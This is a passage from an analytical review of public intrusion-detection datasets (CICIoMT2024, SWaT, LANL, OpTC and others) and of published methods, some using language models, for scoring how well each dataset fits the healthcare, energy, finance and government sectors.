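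WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is small but includes patients' vital signs. Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL) connected sensors on a patient's body to a gateway and a server, and placed an attacker between the gateway and the server who read or changed the data. Each record has 35 network features and eight biometric ones, so a detector can check whether a reading is medically plausible as well as whether the traffic looks odd. The dataset's creators labelled a record as an attack if it contained the hardware address of the attacker's laptop, so a model that sees that address can identify the attacks without learning anything else.

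The Polytechnic of Leiria in Portugal made *IoMT-TrafficData*, which contains Bluetooth captures and ordinary internet traffic. It provides the internet traffic both as packets and as flows. A later release, *CICIoMT2024 + IoMT-TrafficData*, combines this dataset with the Canadian one and sorts all the attacks into five groups: two kinds of flood, MQTT attacks, reconnaissance and spoofing.

None of the four datasets contains ransomware or an intruder moving from one machine to the next, and none has DICOM or HL7 traffic from hospital imaging or records systems. They cover threats to a bedside sensor on an open network, while the first threats in a hospital's profile are stolen passwords, software flaws and ransomware in the office systems. TON_IoT, a dataset from UNSW Canberra, does include ransomware, but its testbed imitates household and industrial devices.

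MedSec-25 comes closer to a hospital intrusion. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026) describes it as having 554,534 flow records and a campaign in four phases: reconnaissance, initial access, movement between machines and copying data out. The equipment is again small computers with medical sensors, and the protocols are MQTT, web traffic, file transfer, remote login and name lookups.

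Simulated devices are common elsewhere too. The IoT-Healthcare dataset imitates an intensive care unit with 18 virtual devices, and *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* warns that none of them shows the behaviour of physical equipment. IoTFlock, the software that simulated them, also generated the 15 simulated devices in CICIoMT2024, so good results on both datasets are weaker evidence that a detection method works than they seem.

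Real hospital traffic has only recently become public, and only in part. In *HospNet26*, Doménech Fons, Pilgermann and Pegueroles (2026) released features from one week of traffic on the internal network of Helios, a German hospital group. The files contain up to 72 statistics per record but no packets, and their description mentions no attacks. A buyer could use them to see how often a detector raises an alarm on ordinary hospital traffic, if the detector can work from the same statistics. Training a model on these records as "normal" and on CICIoMT2024 as "attack" would be a mistake, because the model could succeed by learning the differences between a German hospital network and a Canadian laboratory network instead of learning to detect attacks.

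*Between Aspiration and Reality* (2026) compared traffic from a real hospital with two public datasets. Features computed over windows of packets differed greatly between them, while features computed per flow were more stable. The public data also missed much of the variety in the hospital's traffic and its changes over time. These results are a reason to be cautious about CICIoMT2024, whose tables use packet windows, and a modest reason to prefer flow records.

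The closest public resource for imaging is *DICOM Traffic Record from Different Medical Imaging Devices*. It models seven days of transfers to a hospital's image archive and lists the time, number of images and size of each series. The record is meant for testing archives and has no attacks, but an engineer could use it to generate realistic image transfers on a test network and count how many a detector wrongly flags as data theft.

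### Energy

The best-known industrial datasets, SWaT and WADI, come from small working water plants that the iTrust centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built. SWaT treats water in six stages. Its original 2015 recording lasts 11 days, with 36 attacks on the last four, mostly made by changing readings or commands on their way to a controller. The release includes network traffic and a reading every second from 51 sensors and actuators (such as pumps and valves). WADI imitates the pipes that deliver water to customers. Its recording lasts 16 days, with 15 attacks on the last two, and covers 123 sensors and actuators.

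A power company can use these datasets to test whether a detector flags a forged physical reading. It can learn little from them about how a grid behaves, because a breaker acts in milliseconds while a water tank takes minutes to fill. SWaT's controllers also communicate over EtherNet/IP, which is not one of the usual grid protocols.

HAI, from a South Korean state research institute, is closer to the energy sector. Its data comes from a real boiler, turbine and water-treatment rig linked by a power station simulator. The 2021 release covers about 15 days and 50 attacks. It contains only process readings, so it is useful for process-aware detectors, which check physical readings and commands, but not for detectors that use network flows.

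Two other datasets record substation traffic. CIC-Modbus2023, another release from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, uses a simulated substation whose devices communicate over Modbus. The attacker works from an outside machine, a compromised control computer or a compromised substation device, and floods devices with queries, replays old messages, injects false data or overwrites settings. Because the attacker sometimes uses a legitimate machine, a detector can't rely only on spotting unfamiliar addresses. PowerDuck comes from a physical substation testbed in Germany and records GOOSE, the IEC 61850 messages that can trip a breaker. Every packet the attacker sent is labelled, which is more precise than labelling by time. The dataset covers only one protocol on one local network, with no route in from an office.

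The *IEC 60870-5-104 Intrusion Detection Dataset* contains unauthorised commands and floods sent over that control-centre protocol, and includes the raw packets. Of these datasets, it is the closest match to the 2016 Industroyer attack.

None of these datasets would match much of a profile based on the Polish sabotage. They contain attacks on industrial protocols and physical readings, but no logins with factory-set passwords or loading of corrupt firmware.

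### A review of 83 industrial datasets

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, August 2026) contains the fullest count of industrial datasets. The researchers searched four academic databases for reviews published since 2019, kept 16 of the 361 records they found, and added two comparative studies traced through citations. They listed all 83 datasets that these 18 works discuss and coded each one for the attacker's goals, the stage of the attack, the layer of the plant that the data came from, the origin of the data, and the quality of the labels.

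The headline percentages use all 83 datasets as the base. Of these, 42 are general benchmarks or recordings of household and other connected devices, to which the review's scheme of plant layers does not apply. The right-hand column below shows a recount of the review's table for the 41 industrial datasets alone.

| What the dataset contains | All 83 | The 41 industrial ones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that disrupt control of equipment | 71 (85.5%) | 36 (88%) |
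| An attack followed through several stages | 7 (8.4%) | 6 (15%) |
| Data recorded entirely in real operations | 13 (15.7%) | 4 (10%) |
| Data from real operations that include an attack | 6 (7%) | 0 |

The review describes 85.5% of the 83 datasets as "concentrated" on late-stage disruption, but that figure counts every dataset with at least one disruptive attack. Earlier steps such as scanning or gaining a foothold appear in 46 datasets, usually as separate episodes. The 48 datasets (57.8%) coded as covering only the late stage are better evidence of the imbalance, but that count is uncertain because the coders included NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, which have no industrial equipment to disrupt.

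Similar doubts apply to the seven datasets that make up the 8.4%. The review describes them as covering attacks that cross from the office network to the plant, although the category it puts them in also covers any scenario with several stages. One of them, NF-UQ-NIDS, merges flow records from general and device datasets and includes no plant. Another, BATADAL, is a computer simulation of a water network. The remaining five include SWaT and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC APT IIoT Dataset 2024*, which records a campaign modelled on APT29, a Russian state group, in an industrial testbed. APT29 is best known for espionage, so this dataset suits the utility sector's most frequent motive better than its most harmful one.

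The last row of the table matters most to an operator. The four industrial datasets from real operations hold logs from an energy management system and data from buildings, such as heating and power consumption. The review records no attacks in any of them. Its other nine datasets from real operations come from household devices or from decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Anyone who wants industrial attack data has to use data from a laboratory or a simulation.

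The datasets' labels are better than their other features. In 89.2% of the datasets, the researchers carried out the attacks live instead of adding them to the files afterwards, but many datasets label only a broad period as "attack". If a valve begins to drift before that period, or the plant takes an hour to recover after it, those readings are labeled normal, and a detector that gives an early warning scores lower. The review also found no data taken directly from the lowest layer of a plant, where field devices measure and control the physical process.

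The review reports "no streaming evaluation", meaning that none of its 18 source works reports a test that feeds a detector traffic in the order it arrives and measures delay and computing load. The finding does not cover the 83 datasets. A survey can leave out a test that one of its studies ran, so the finding is stronger evidence that surveys neglect such tests than that the field lacks them. Only seven of the 18 deal properly with how researchers divide data into training and test sets. This matters for plants because one second's readings closely resemble the next second's, so a random division puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. Two of the 18 give enough detail for others to repeat the work.

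Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that their main weakness is coding datasets largely from what other reviews had written about them, so any error or omission there carries over. Neither CIC-Modbus2023 nor PowerDuck is among the 83 datasets. The selection also favours old and popular data. SWaT appears in 12 of the 18 source works, and EPIC, an electric power testbed at the same Singapore centre, appears in five. The percentages describe the datasets that researchers write surveys about. They probably show accurately how scarce real attacks and multi-stage attacks are, but they are not a full count of the datasets a power company could use.

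### Finance

No public recording of traffic from a bank's or insurer's own network is in common research use. A little-known one may exist, because researchers overlook many datasets, but a bank should plan on having none. No widely used dataset records attacks over the SWIFT network or attacks involving ISO 8583 card messages.

Almost all the results of a search for "financial fraud dataset" are tables of payments. The best known, from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, has 284,807 card payments that European customers made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each row gives the time, the amount and 28 columns of numbers that the makers transformed to hide their meaning. The dataset has no network addresses, ports, packets or connection times.

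A model trained on card payments predicts whether the real customer made a purchase, which is a different task from detecting an intruder on a network. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank involved both fraud and intrusion. A network detector might have picked up the intruders moving between machines, while the sign of fraud in the payment orders was in their amounts and recipients. A card fraud model would not have helped with the intrusion, and its score is not evidence of how well a network product would perform.

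CSIC 2010, from Spain's national research council, is a partial substitute for data on attacks against customer websites. It contains about 36,000 normal and 25,000 abnormal requests to an imitation online shop, all generated by programs, with attacks such as SQL injection. Credential stuffing and abuse of business logic, both prominent in the finance profile, consist of requests that look normal individually, so a dataset of malformed requests is a poor source for learning to detect them. For a bank's office network, the large government recordings are probably the best public option, because they come from networks with many users and include attackers who log in as staff.

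### Government

Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), part of the US Department of Energy, has released records from its own internal network, though no ministry has published its traffic as a widely used research dataset. The 2015 release covers 58 days and about 1.6 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. The events are logins, programs starting and stopping, DNS lookups, and traffic flows recorded at several routers. LANL replaced the names of users and machines with codes. During the recording, authorised testers posing as attackers used stolen credentials to move through the network, and a separate file lists 749 of their logins.

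The LANL data are unusually realistic because the normal activity comes from real staff and attacks are rare, with 749 hostile logins among more than a billion. They also cover the misuse of valid accounts, which is prominent in the government profile. Only the hostile logins are labelled, so treating every other event as harmless would mislabel anything else the testers did. A second release, in 2017, has about 90 days of flows and Windows logs but no labelled attacks, so it can help measure false alarms but not recall.

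DARPA's OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) dataset comes from hundreds of Windows 10 computers that its contractors ran on an isolated network in 2019, with scripts imitating the users. Testers attacked the network for three days. They took control of machines with PowerShell tools, moved to others, copied data out, and on the last day spread a malicious software update. OpTC has about 17 billion events, and fewer than one in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Most events describe files and programs on the computers, so the dataset suits detection software that runs on each machine better than it suits network sensors, although it also includes network logs.

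Neither dataset includes attacks on staff cloud accounts, because both record only internal networks. LANL's traffic also comes from a research laboratory about a decade ago, before most offices moved their email to outside providers. The general benchmarks include website floods, the most common government incident in ENISA's count, but floods generated in a laboratory are smaller and more uniform than those activists organise across thousands of machines.

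### Why operators do not release their traffic

Privacy law is the usual explanation for the shortage of public healthcare data. Ahmed and colleagues give it as the main reason, and *Between Aspiration and Reality* gives the same reason for the shortage of real hospital traffic. HL7 messages and DICOM files carry patients' names, and removing the contents does not always remove all the personal data. US health privacy rules list IP addresses among the identifiers to strip from data before release, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that an IP address can count as personal data. Stripping out more information also makes the data less useful. For example, Helios released statistics, so nobody can rerun its week of traffic through a detector that reads packets or recompute the features in another format.

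Organizations have reason to keep network traffic secret even when it contains no patient or customer data. Traffic shows which machines exist, what software they run and which of them communicate, all of which an attacker would otherwise have to scan for. Kampourakis and colleagues add that industrial recordings can reveal process settings, production schedules and the configuration of safety systems. An energy company gains little from publishing such a recording and takes on a lasting risk, because a substation's layout is harder to change than a password.

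The hardest obstacle is that an operator willing to share data may have nothing useful to share, because most networks go most weeks without a serious attack. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) notes that real attacks on the integrity of medical devices are uncommon, legally reportable and unsafe to stage in a clinic, so researchers add artificial attacks to genuine recordings.

When an attack does occur, someone has to label the traffic that belonged to it. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that even experts struggle to verify these labels, and that detection tools can give conflicting results for the same connection. A hospital recovering from ransomware is unlikely to spend analysts' time on labeling.

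Kampourakis and colleagues propose inserting artificial attacks into traffic from a working site. The normal traffic would be realistic and the labels exact, but the inserted attacks may have telltale features, such as an unusual address range or different timing, that a detector could use as a shortcut. Anyone using the data would have to check for such features before trusting a score.

These obstacles mostly concern publishing data. A hospital or bank can often record the normal traffic that public data lack from its own network, for its own security and under its privacy rules. It cannot easily record attacks, and the table below shows where public data can supply them. "None" means that no dataset discussed here holds the item for that sector. TON_IoT, for instance, contains ransomware, but it was recorded on a testbed of household and industrial devices.

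| Content | Healthcare | Finance | Government | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sector's own protocols | DICOM transfer times and sizes, no attacks; no HL7 | None | Office protocols in LANL and OpTC | Modbus, IEC 60870-5-104 and GOOSE, in test networks |
| Normal activity from a working site | HospNet26, statistics only | None | LANL | Energy management logs, no grid traffic |
| Scans and floods | CICIoMT2024, ECU-IoHT, IoMT-TrafficData | General benchmarks only | General benchmarks | CIC-Modbus2023; floods in the IEC 60870-5-104 dataset |
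| Movement between machines | MedSec-25, on a sensor testbed | None from a financial firm; LANL and OpTC as substitutes | LANL, OpTC | CICAPT-IIoT2024, on an industrial testbed |
| Ransomware or disk wiping | None | None | None | None |
| Forged readings or hostile commands | WUSTL-EHMS-2020 | None; card-fraud tables hold payments, not traffic | Not in the profile | HAI, CIC-Modbus2023, PowerDuck, IEC 60870-5-104 dataset |

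## Scoring the match between a dataset and a sector

A buyer can use an inventory of each dataset's contents to check whether an attack is present, but not to decide which of several imperfect datasets best suits their sector. In November 2025 researchers in Bangladesh and Australia published two methods that give each dataset a numerical score for its fit with a sector. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets*, by Adrita Rahman Tory and Khondokar Fida Hasan, scores ten general and device datasets for five sectors. *Mind the Gap*, which they wrote with three colleagues, scores five datasets for the energy sector.

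### From attacker groups to attack relevance

Tory and Hasan start from the attackers. A program searches MITRE's matrix for office networks for groups whose names, aliases or descriptions contain words that stand for a sector. For healthcare, the words are "healthcare", "hospital", "medical", "pharma" and "biotech". The program then counts how many of the matching groups use each technique, according to MITRE's records. The most common technique gets a weight of 1, and the others get weights in proportion. If 20 groups trick staff into opening a malicious file and 8 guess passwords, the weights are 1 and 0.4.

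Next the program matches each attack label in the dataset to a technique. It compares the label's traffic with the dataset's normal traffic and writes a short description that gives the protocol and service and rates features as high, moderate or low. A text model converts this description and MITRE's description of each technique into lists of numbers. The program then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity) and matches the label to the most similar technique above a threshold. If several techniques tie, it chooses the one with the largest sector weight. A label with no match gets a weight of 0.10.

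The attack relevance score then combines the weights with the number of records:

attack relevance = Σ f(a) × W(t(a)) ÷ Σ f(a) × Wmax

Here *a* is each attack label, f(a) is that label's share of the records, t(a) is the technique matched to it, W is that technique's weight for the sector, and Wmax is the largest weight, which is 1. The score is therefore the average sector weight of an attack record and ranges from 0 to 1. The following example uses an invented dataset with three attacks.

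| Attack label | Share of attack records | Sector weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Password guessing | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Malicious file | 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Attack relevance | | | 0.28 |

The score depends heavily on the number of records. If the flood ran ten times as long, the score would drop from 0.28 to 0.13, although the dataset would still contain the same attacks.

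Four more scores go into the total:

- Temporal relevance falls with age. The formula for a dataset's age is 1 ÷ (1 + age ÷ 2), so a two-year-old dataset gets 0.5 and a ten-year-old one 0.17. The program multiplies this by a similar figure for the age of the software flaws that it links to the dataset's techniques.
- Technical environment relevance covers protocols, capture methods, packet contents and realism. Each criterion gets a mark from 0 to 5, and the marks count more or less depending on the sector.
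- Ethical compliance works the same way, with 16 criteria on anonymisation, consent, the integrity of evidence and proper research use.
- Data quality covers matters such as class balance, label errors and missing values. It is the same for every sector.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the five scores. The table below gives only attack relevance, the score that depends most on the sector.

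| Dataset | Healthcare | Finance | Government | Energy | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.527 | 0.554 |
| ECU-IoHT | 0.464 | 0.389 | 0.408 | 0.505 | 0.554 |
| CICIoMT2024 | 0.410 | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.403 | 0.503 | 0.531 |
| Edge-IoT | 0.388 | 0.281 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.447 |
| CICIDS2018 | 0.359 | 0.249 | 0.270 | 0.336 | 0.452 |
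| TON_IoT | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.204 | 0.226 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.173 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| CICIoV-24 | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.356 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.101 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.145 |

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-UNSW-NB15 in 2024, with flow records recomputed from the original UNSW-NB15 packets. Edge-IoT covers connected devices, and CICIoV-24 comes from the internal network of a car. Finance has the lowest top score of the five sectors, at 0.395. Tory and Hasan conclude that public data lacks the attacks banks face, which is plausible because nobody has published a bank's traffic. They recommend CIC-UNSW-NB15 or ECU-IoHT for a hospital's general network and CICIoMT2024 for its medical device network.

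### Five questions for two language models

*Mind the Gap* begins with a hand-picked list of seven malware families, three campaigns against the Ukrainian grid and five attacker groups. MITRE's two matrices record 274 techniques for them. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly calls these incidents.) Each technique's risk score rises with the number of entries on the list that use it and with the harm it can do. The risk scores rank the techniques but don't affect the coverage score.

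A script then keeps only techniques that a network sensor might see. It searches MITRE's list of data sources for words such as "Network", "Packet" or "Protocol", and 94 of the 274 techniques pass.

For each of the 94 techniques and each of five datasets, the researchers put five yes/no questions to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini:

1. Does the dataset contain a comparable type of attack?
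2. Does it record the protocol that the technique relies on?
3. Does it come from the same kind of network, office or industrial?
4. Does it expose the packet or process features needed to detect the attack?
5. Does it hold more than token examples of the attack?

Each yes answer adds 0.2 to the score. The researchers then convert the sum into a label: full coverage (worth 1), partial (0.5), unknown (0.25) or none (0). They don't specify which label a sum of 0.6 or 0.8 receives. If the models disagree, the researchers use the lower label.

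| Dataset | Mean coverage | Techniques fully covered, of 94 | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 0.563 | 35 | 31.9% |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.547 | 26 | 72.3% |
| CIC-Modbus2023 | 0.516 | 32 | 47.9% |
| SWaT | 0.378 | 11 | 61.7% |
| WADI | 0.378 | 11 | 61.7% |

Sherlock is a 2025 dataset from a simulated power grid. Its first place for the energy sector is plausible because it combines IEC 60870-5-104 traffic with physical readings and includes multi-stage attacks. The second-place dataset, only 0.016 behind, is a more surprising match because it is an office recording with no industrial protocol. It scores well partly because many of the 94 techniques belong to the office side of an attack, where intrusions into power companies usually begin.

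### Adding datasets together

A power company can use more than one dataset, so the researchers also calculated the coverage of combinations. CICIDS2017 and Sherlock together cover 87% of the 94 techniques, and adding CIC-Modbus2023 raises this to 92%. The researchers call these three datasets the minimum viable coverage.

These percentages count partly covered techniques. CICIDS2017 fully covers 26 techniques and Sherlock 35, so the pair can fully cover 61 at most, or 65%. The rest of the 87% must come from techniques labeled as partly covered. The 94% coverage reported for all five datasets is also doubtful, because the paper lists only one of the 94 techniques as missing. One missing technique would give 98.9%, and 94% would mean that about six are missing.

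Even if the arithmetic is correct, 92% coverage means only that for 92% of the techniques, at least one of the three datasets contains something related. It does not mean that a detector trained on them would catch 92% of attacks. The datasets were recorded on unconnected networks, so none of them shows an intruder who gets in through an office mailbox and reaches a substation weeks later. A model trained on the merged data may also learn to tell the laboratories apart instead of recognizing attacks.

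Combining the datasets' coverage is more useful for showing what they miss than what they include. None of the five datasets covers the use of Windows administrative shares, which let an intruder with an administrator's password open another computer's disk over the network. The datasets also barely cover the transfer of attack tools between machines or several kinds of tampering with industrial controllers. The Polish sabotage shows why the first gap matters, since the intruders changed settings on operator computers to make the disks reachable over the network.

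Other researchers found the same gap by reading dataset descriptions. Termanini, Bourdoucen and colleagues (2026), in *Intrusion Detection Datasets for IIoT and ICS*, assigned the attacks in 23 industrial datasets to the twelve tactics of MITRE's industrial matrix. They matched 19 of the datasets to Impact, the stage at which the attacker does the damage, and only one, X-IIoTID, to movement between machines. They matched SWaT and WADI to three tactics each, all concerned with disturbing the industrial process. In a much broader set of studies, Chizari and colleagues also found limited coverage of what attackers do after a break-in.

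The gap is narrower than these results suggest, because each team examined only the datasets it had selected. The office network recordings from Los Alamos and DARPA's OpTC, which were not among the five datasets or the 23, both show intruders moving between machines. A power company could use them for the part of an attack that takes place on its office network.

### One dataset, different scores

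CICIDS2017 is the only dataset with scores from both methods, so it allows a direct comparison. Its attack relevance for energy is 0.129, which ranks it ninth of ten, below NSL-KDD, whose traffic dates from 1998. In *Mind the Gap*, it scores 0.547 for energy and ranks second of five.

The two numbers are on different scales. Attack relevance averages over attack records, so a dataset full of floods and port scans scores low if the sector's groups rarely use them. The five-question score averages over techniques, and it is higher when a dataset has the right protocol and kind of network as well as the right attack. Both approaches are defensible, but a power company that read only one paper would either discard CICIDS2017 or make it half of a recommended pair. Tory and Hasan seem to have overlooked the difference. Their paper says the energy study gives CICIDS2017 a coverage of 0.38, but that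 is the figure for SWaT and WADI.

A third method from the same group produced another large discrepancy in August 2026. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage*, Khanom, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied attackers of banks, but not of insurers or cryptocurrency exchanges. They collected 210 techniques from 12 malware families and 12 attacker groups, and asked four language models which of these a passive network sensor could detect without decrypting traffic or seeing inside computers. When fewer than three models agreed, which happened in 21 cases, the researchers decided by hand. This left 68 techniques, of which 21 were classed as detectable and 47 as partly detectable.

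The same four models then classified each of the 68 techniques as directly present, indirectly present or absent in each of five datasets. "Indirectly present" means the dataset contains related traffic, such as a scan that implies an attempt to list services. UNSW-NB15 had the highest coverage, at 82.2%, with each technique weighted by how much banking attackers use it. In the earlier paper, its attack relevance for finance was 0.381.

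Most of UNSW-NB15's 82.2% coverage score is indirect. Only 18.4 percentage points come from techniques the dataset contains directly, and the other 63.8 come from related traffic. The formula weights both equally. It also counts some disagreements between models as coverage. If two models rate a technique "direct" and two rate it "none", the technique counts as indirect and adds its full weight to the score. No dataset in the study reached 19% direct coverage. A bank should quote the direct figure and treat it as a measure of what the dataset labels, not as a detection rate.

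### Attacks that land on the wrong technique

Some of the attack relevance scores are implausible. ECU-IoHT, a recording of medical sensors, scores higher for retail (0.554) than for healthcare (0.464). CICIoV-24, which contains floods and forged messages about a car's speed, engine and steering, scores three times as high for retail as for healthcare. CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 share most of their attacks, yet their healthcare scores are 0.101 and 0.359.

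The keywords probably account for part of this. The retail keywords include "Customer" and "Supply Chain", which can describe the victims of groups in any industry, and "POS" (point of sale), which also occurs inside "purpose" and "exposed" if the search ignores case. The finance keywords include "financial". MITRE describes many criminal groups as financially motivated, whoever their victims are, so a simple text search would count a gang that extorts hospitals as one that attacks banks. The energy study's hand-picked list avoids these false matches, but some of its entries aren't specific to energy either. It includes WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread through every industry, and it shares the TrickBot malware and the Lazarus Group with the banking list.

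Matching labels to techniques is the larger problem. Tory and Hasan tested 17 text models on the 14 attack labels of CICIDS2018, for which other researchers had already worked out the right techniques. They chose a small general-purpose model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which found the main technique for three labels and another acceptable technique for six more. The paper in one place calls the combined total, 9 of 14 or 64%, the exact-match rate, but the true exact-match rate is 3 of 14, or 21%. Two of the other models found six exact matches. A model trained on MITRE's descriptions had the highest combined total, 11 of 14, but also only three exact matches.

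Exact matches matter because each weight belongs to one technique. If the program matches a label to a neighbouring technique, the label takes that technique's weight, and the error affects every record with that label. The test was also small, covering fourteen labels from one dataset, and the authors did not repeat it on the medical, vehicle or other device datasets they later scored.

ECU-IoHT shows how badly the matching can go wrong. Tory and Hasan name it among the datasets with strong coverage of two techniques common in attacks on hospitals, running commands through PowerShell and copying tools onto a compromised machine. The dataset contains neither, since its attacks are floods, port scans and address spoofing. Smurf floods make up 89% of its attack records, so under the published formula its healthcare score of 0.464 is possible only if the program matched those floods to a technique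 with a weight of about 0.4 or more. Few groups in MITRE's catalogue are recorded as using floods, so the most likely explanation is that the text model rated the description of the flood's traffic as similar to the description of a different technique.

The tie-breaking rule biases scores upward because it uses the sector's weights to help choose a label's technique, and each tie goes to the technique that raises the score. The same flood can therefore stand for one technique when the program scores healthcare and for another when it scores retail.

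### Formulas that do not give the printed numbers

The attack relevance paper defines its main score in two ways. The formula above averages over attack records. The pseudocode adds up the weights of the sector's techniques that appear in the dataset, however many records each one has, and divides by the total weight of all the sector's techniques.

The formula and the pseudocode give different scores for the invented dataset. Suppose the sector's groups also use PowerShell, with a weight of 0.8, and copy tools onto compromised machines, with a weight of 0.7. The weights of all five techniques add up to 3.0 and those of the three in the dataset to 1.5, so the pseudocode gives 0.50 where the formula gave 0.28. If the malicious file makes up one record in a thousand instead of one in ten, and floods replace the missing records, the formula gives 0.19 and the pseudocode still gives 0.50. The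 paper does not make clear which version produced the table. It describes a score of 0.168 as covering less than 20% of the relevant techniques, which fits the pseudocode. However, a dataset with only a handful of attack types, such as ECU-IoHT, could hardly reach 0.464 with the pseudocode, which suggests the formula was used.

Readers can recompute the ethics scores because the paper prints both the marks and the weights. For healthcare, NSL-KDD's weighted marks total 110 out of a possible 345, or 0.32, but the printed score is 0.017. The same calculation gives 0.88 for CICIoMT2024, where the paper prints 0.058. The errors do not share a common factor, so simple rescaling would not correct the column. The technical environment scores look wrong in a similar way. The highest is 0.077 on a scale that runs to 1, although the paper gives CICIoMT2024 three marks out of five for protocol variety.

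The paper's printed data quality scores fit a maximum mark of 3, although the text states a scale of 0 to 5. CICIDS2017 gets a 2 on every listed criterion, which would give 0.40 on the stated scale, but its printed score is 0.667, or two out of three. The final scores for TON_IoT and CIC-UNSW-NB15 also don't match their marks. TON_IoT has almost all 3s and CIC-UNSW-NB15 mostly 2s, yet TON_IoT scores 0.704 and CIC-UNSW-NB15 scores 0.926. The text mentions a 3 for CIC-UNSW-NB15, so the two column headings in the table of marks are probably swapped. UNSW-NB15 has no marks of its own and has the same 0.926 score as CIC-UNSW-NB15, which is derived from it.

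The temporal score for UNSW-NB15 in retail is impossible. The dataset was ten years old when the authors scored it, and the age formula caps its score at 0.17, but the paper lists 0.241, the same value as in the row for CICIoV-24. The authors then cite this number as a sign that an old dataset can stay current, and suggest that retailers who train on UNSW-NB15 may need to retrain less often. If the retail score were about 0.065, like the dataset's scores for other sectors, UNSW-NB15 would also no longer have the highest average in the study.

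The temporal score uses a dataset's release date instead of the date of its traffic. CIC-UNSW-NB15 counts as a 2024 dataset although its packets are from 2015. CICIoMT2024, recorded with new devices, scores only 0.052 for healthcare, less than UNSW-NB15. The formula would give CICIoMT2024 about the same score if its techniques dated from around 2002. The pseudocode links each technique to the single software flaw with the most similar description, so a match with one very old flaw could explain the low score.

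Taking the average then hides most of what the other scores contain. The table shows the five parts for healthcare.

| Dataset | Attack relevance | Temporal | Technical | Ethics | Data quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 0.477 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 0.926 | 0.320 |
| CICIoMT2024 | 0.410 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.058 | 0.704 | 0.258 |
| ECU-IoHT | 0.464 | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.519 | 0.239 |
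| CICIDS2017 | 0.101 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.667 | 0.177 |

Data quality makes up between 40% and 75% of every total in the study, and it does not depend on the sector. For finance, Edge-IoT scores higher than ECU-IoHT (0.237 against 0.226) despite its lower attack relevance (0.281 against 0.389). The swapped columns matter for the same reason. If CIC-UNSW-NB15's data quality were 0.704, its lead over CICIoMT2024 for healthcare would shrink from 0.062 to 0.018.

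Tory and Hasan don't mention these weaknesses, but they acknowledge others. They accept that similarity between texts can miss differences in meaning, that their sector weights are partly subjective and treat all organisations in a sector alike, and that a single rate of ageing is too simple. They also note that MITRE's catalogue and the public lists of software flaws favour attacks that are already documented. To support their scores, they ran a small live test in which detectors trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD had to spot network scans. These two datasets have the highest and lowest average scores, so the test provides little evidence about the eight in between.

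### How far the language models agree

*Mind the Gap* used two language models to reduce the bias of relying on one, but they often gave different labels. The paper reports 51.9% overall agreement, while the five rates in its results average 55.1%. The two figures should match because each dataset has the same 94 techniques. Neither figure is corrected for the agreement expected by chance when two models choose among four labels.

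Agreement was highest for CICIDS2017, which has been written about for years, and lowest for Sherlock, which had only just come out. The models may know CICIDS2017 from their training, but for Sherlock they had little to go on besides the researchers' summary. The score for CICIDS2017 is therefore the least certain, and the researchers advise caution about such results.

Sherlock's figures also contradict each other. An agreement of 31.9% means that the models gave the same label to 30 of the 94 techniques. Because the lower label stands when the models disagree, a technique counts as fully covered only if both models labelled it that way. At most 30 techniques can therefore be fully covered, but the paper reports 35. Unless the authors measured agreement on something other than the labels, they did not apply this rule throughout.

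The questions can give a high score to a dataset that doesn't contain the attack. Suppose a substation recording contains floods and replayed messages over Modbus, and a power company asks whether it covers a command that stops a controller. The answer to the first question is no, but questions two to four add 0.6 because the protocol, industrial setting and packet features all match. The answer to the fifth should also be no, but a model that answers it for attacks in general would raise the total to 0.8, even though the recording has no stop commands for training a detector. Such inflated scores may explain why CIC-Modbus2023, with nine types of attack, "fully" covers 32 techniques, and why SWaT and WADI, which record different processes and publish different kinds of data, have identical results to three decimal places.

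Khanom and colleagues improved on this by using four models, documenting the sensor's limits, publishing their prompts and separating direct from indirect coverage. They also criticise the energy study for relying on two models and for ignoring what a passive sensor cannot observe. Their own models still disagreed, splitting two against two on half of the 68 techniques for CTU-13, a recording of botnet traffic. Khanom and colleagues blame the dataset's coarse labels for this. Their list of detectable techniques also depends on the voting rule. They report that requiring unanimity would have removed 35% of the list.

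More capable models would probably agree more often, but they would still be judging the researchers' summary of each dataset, not its files, and four models can agree on an error in that summary. Counting the records in each class would catch some of these errors, since a class such as worms in UNSW-NB15 may contain very few flows.

### Using the scores

Given these errors, nobody should choose one dataset over another because it scores 0.32 rather than 0.26. The scores can help a buyer with the earlier and smaller decision of which datasets to download and inspect first. For that, the buyer should look only at attack relevance and check whether the ranking holds under a different method. NSL-KDD ranks near the bottom for every sector on nearly every measure, and its age would rule it out anyway. CICIDS2017 ranks near the bottom in some papers and near the top in others, so its rank isn't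 reliable.

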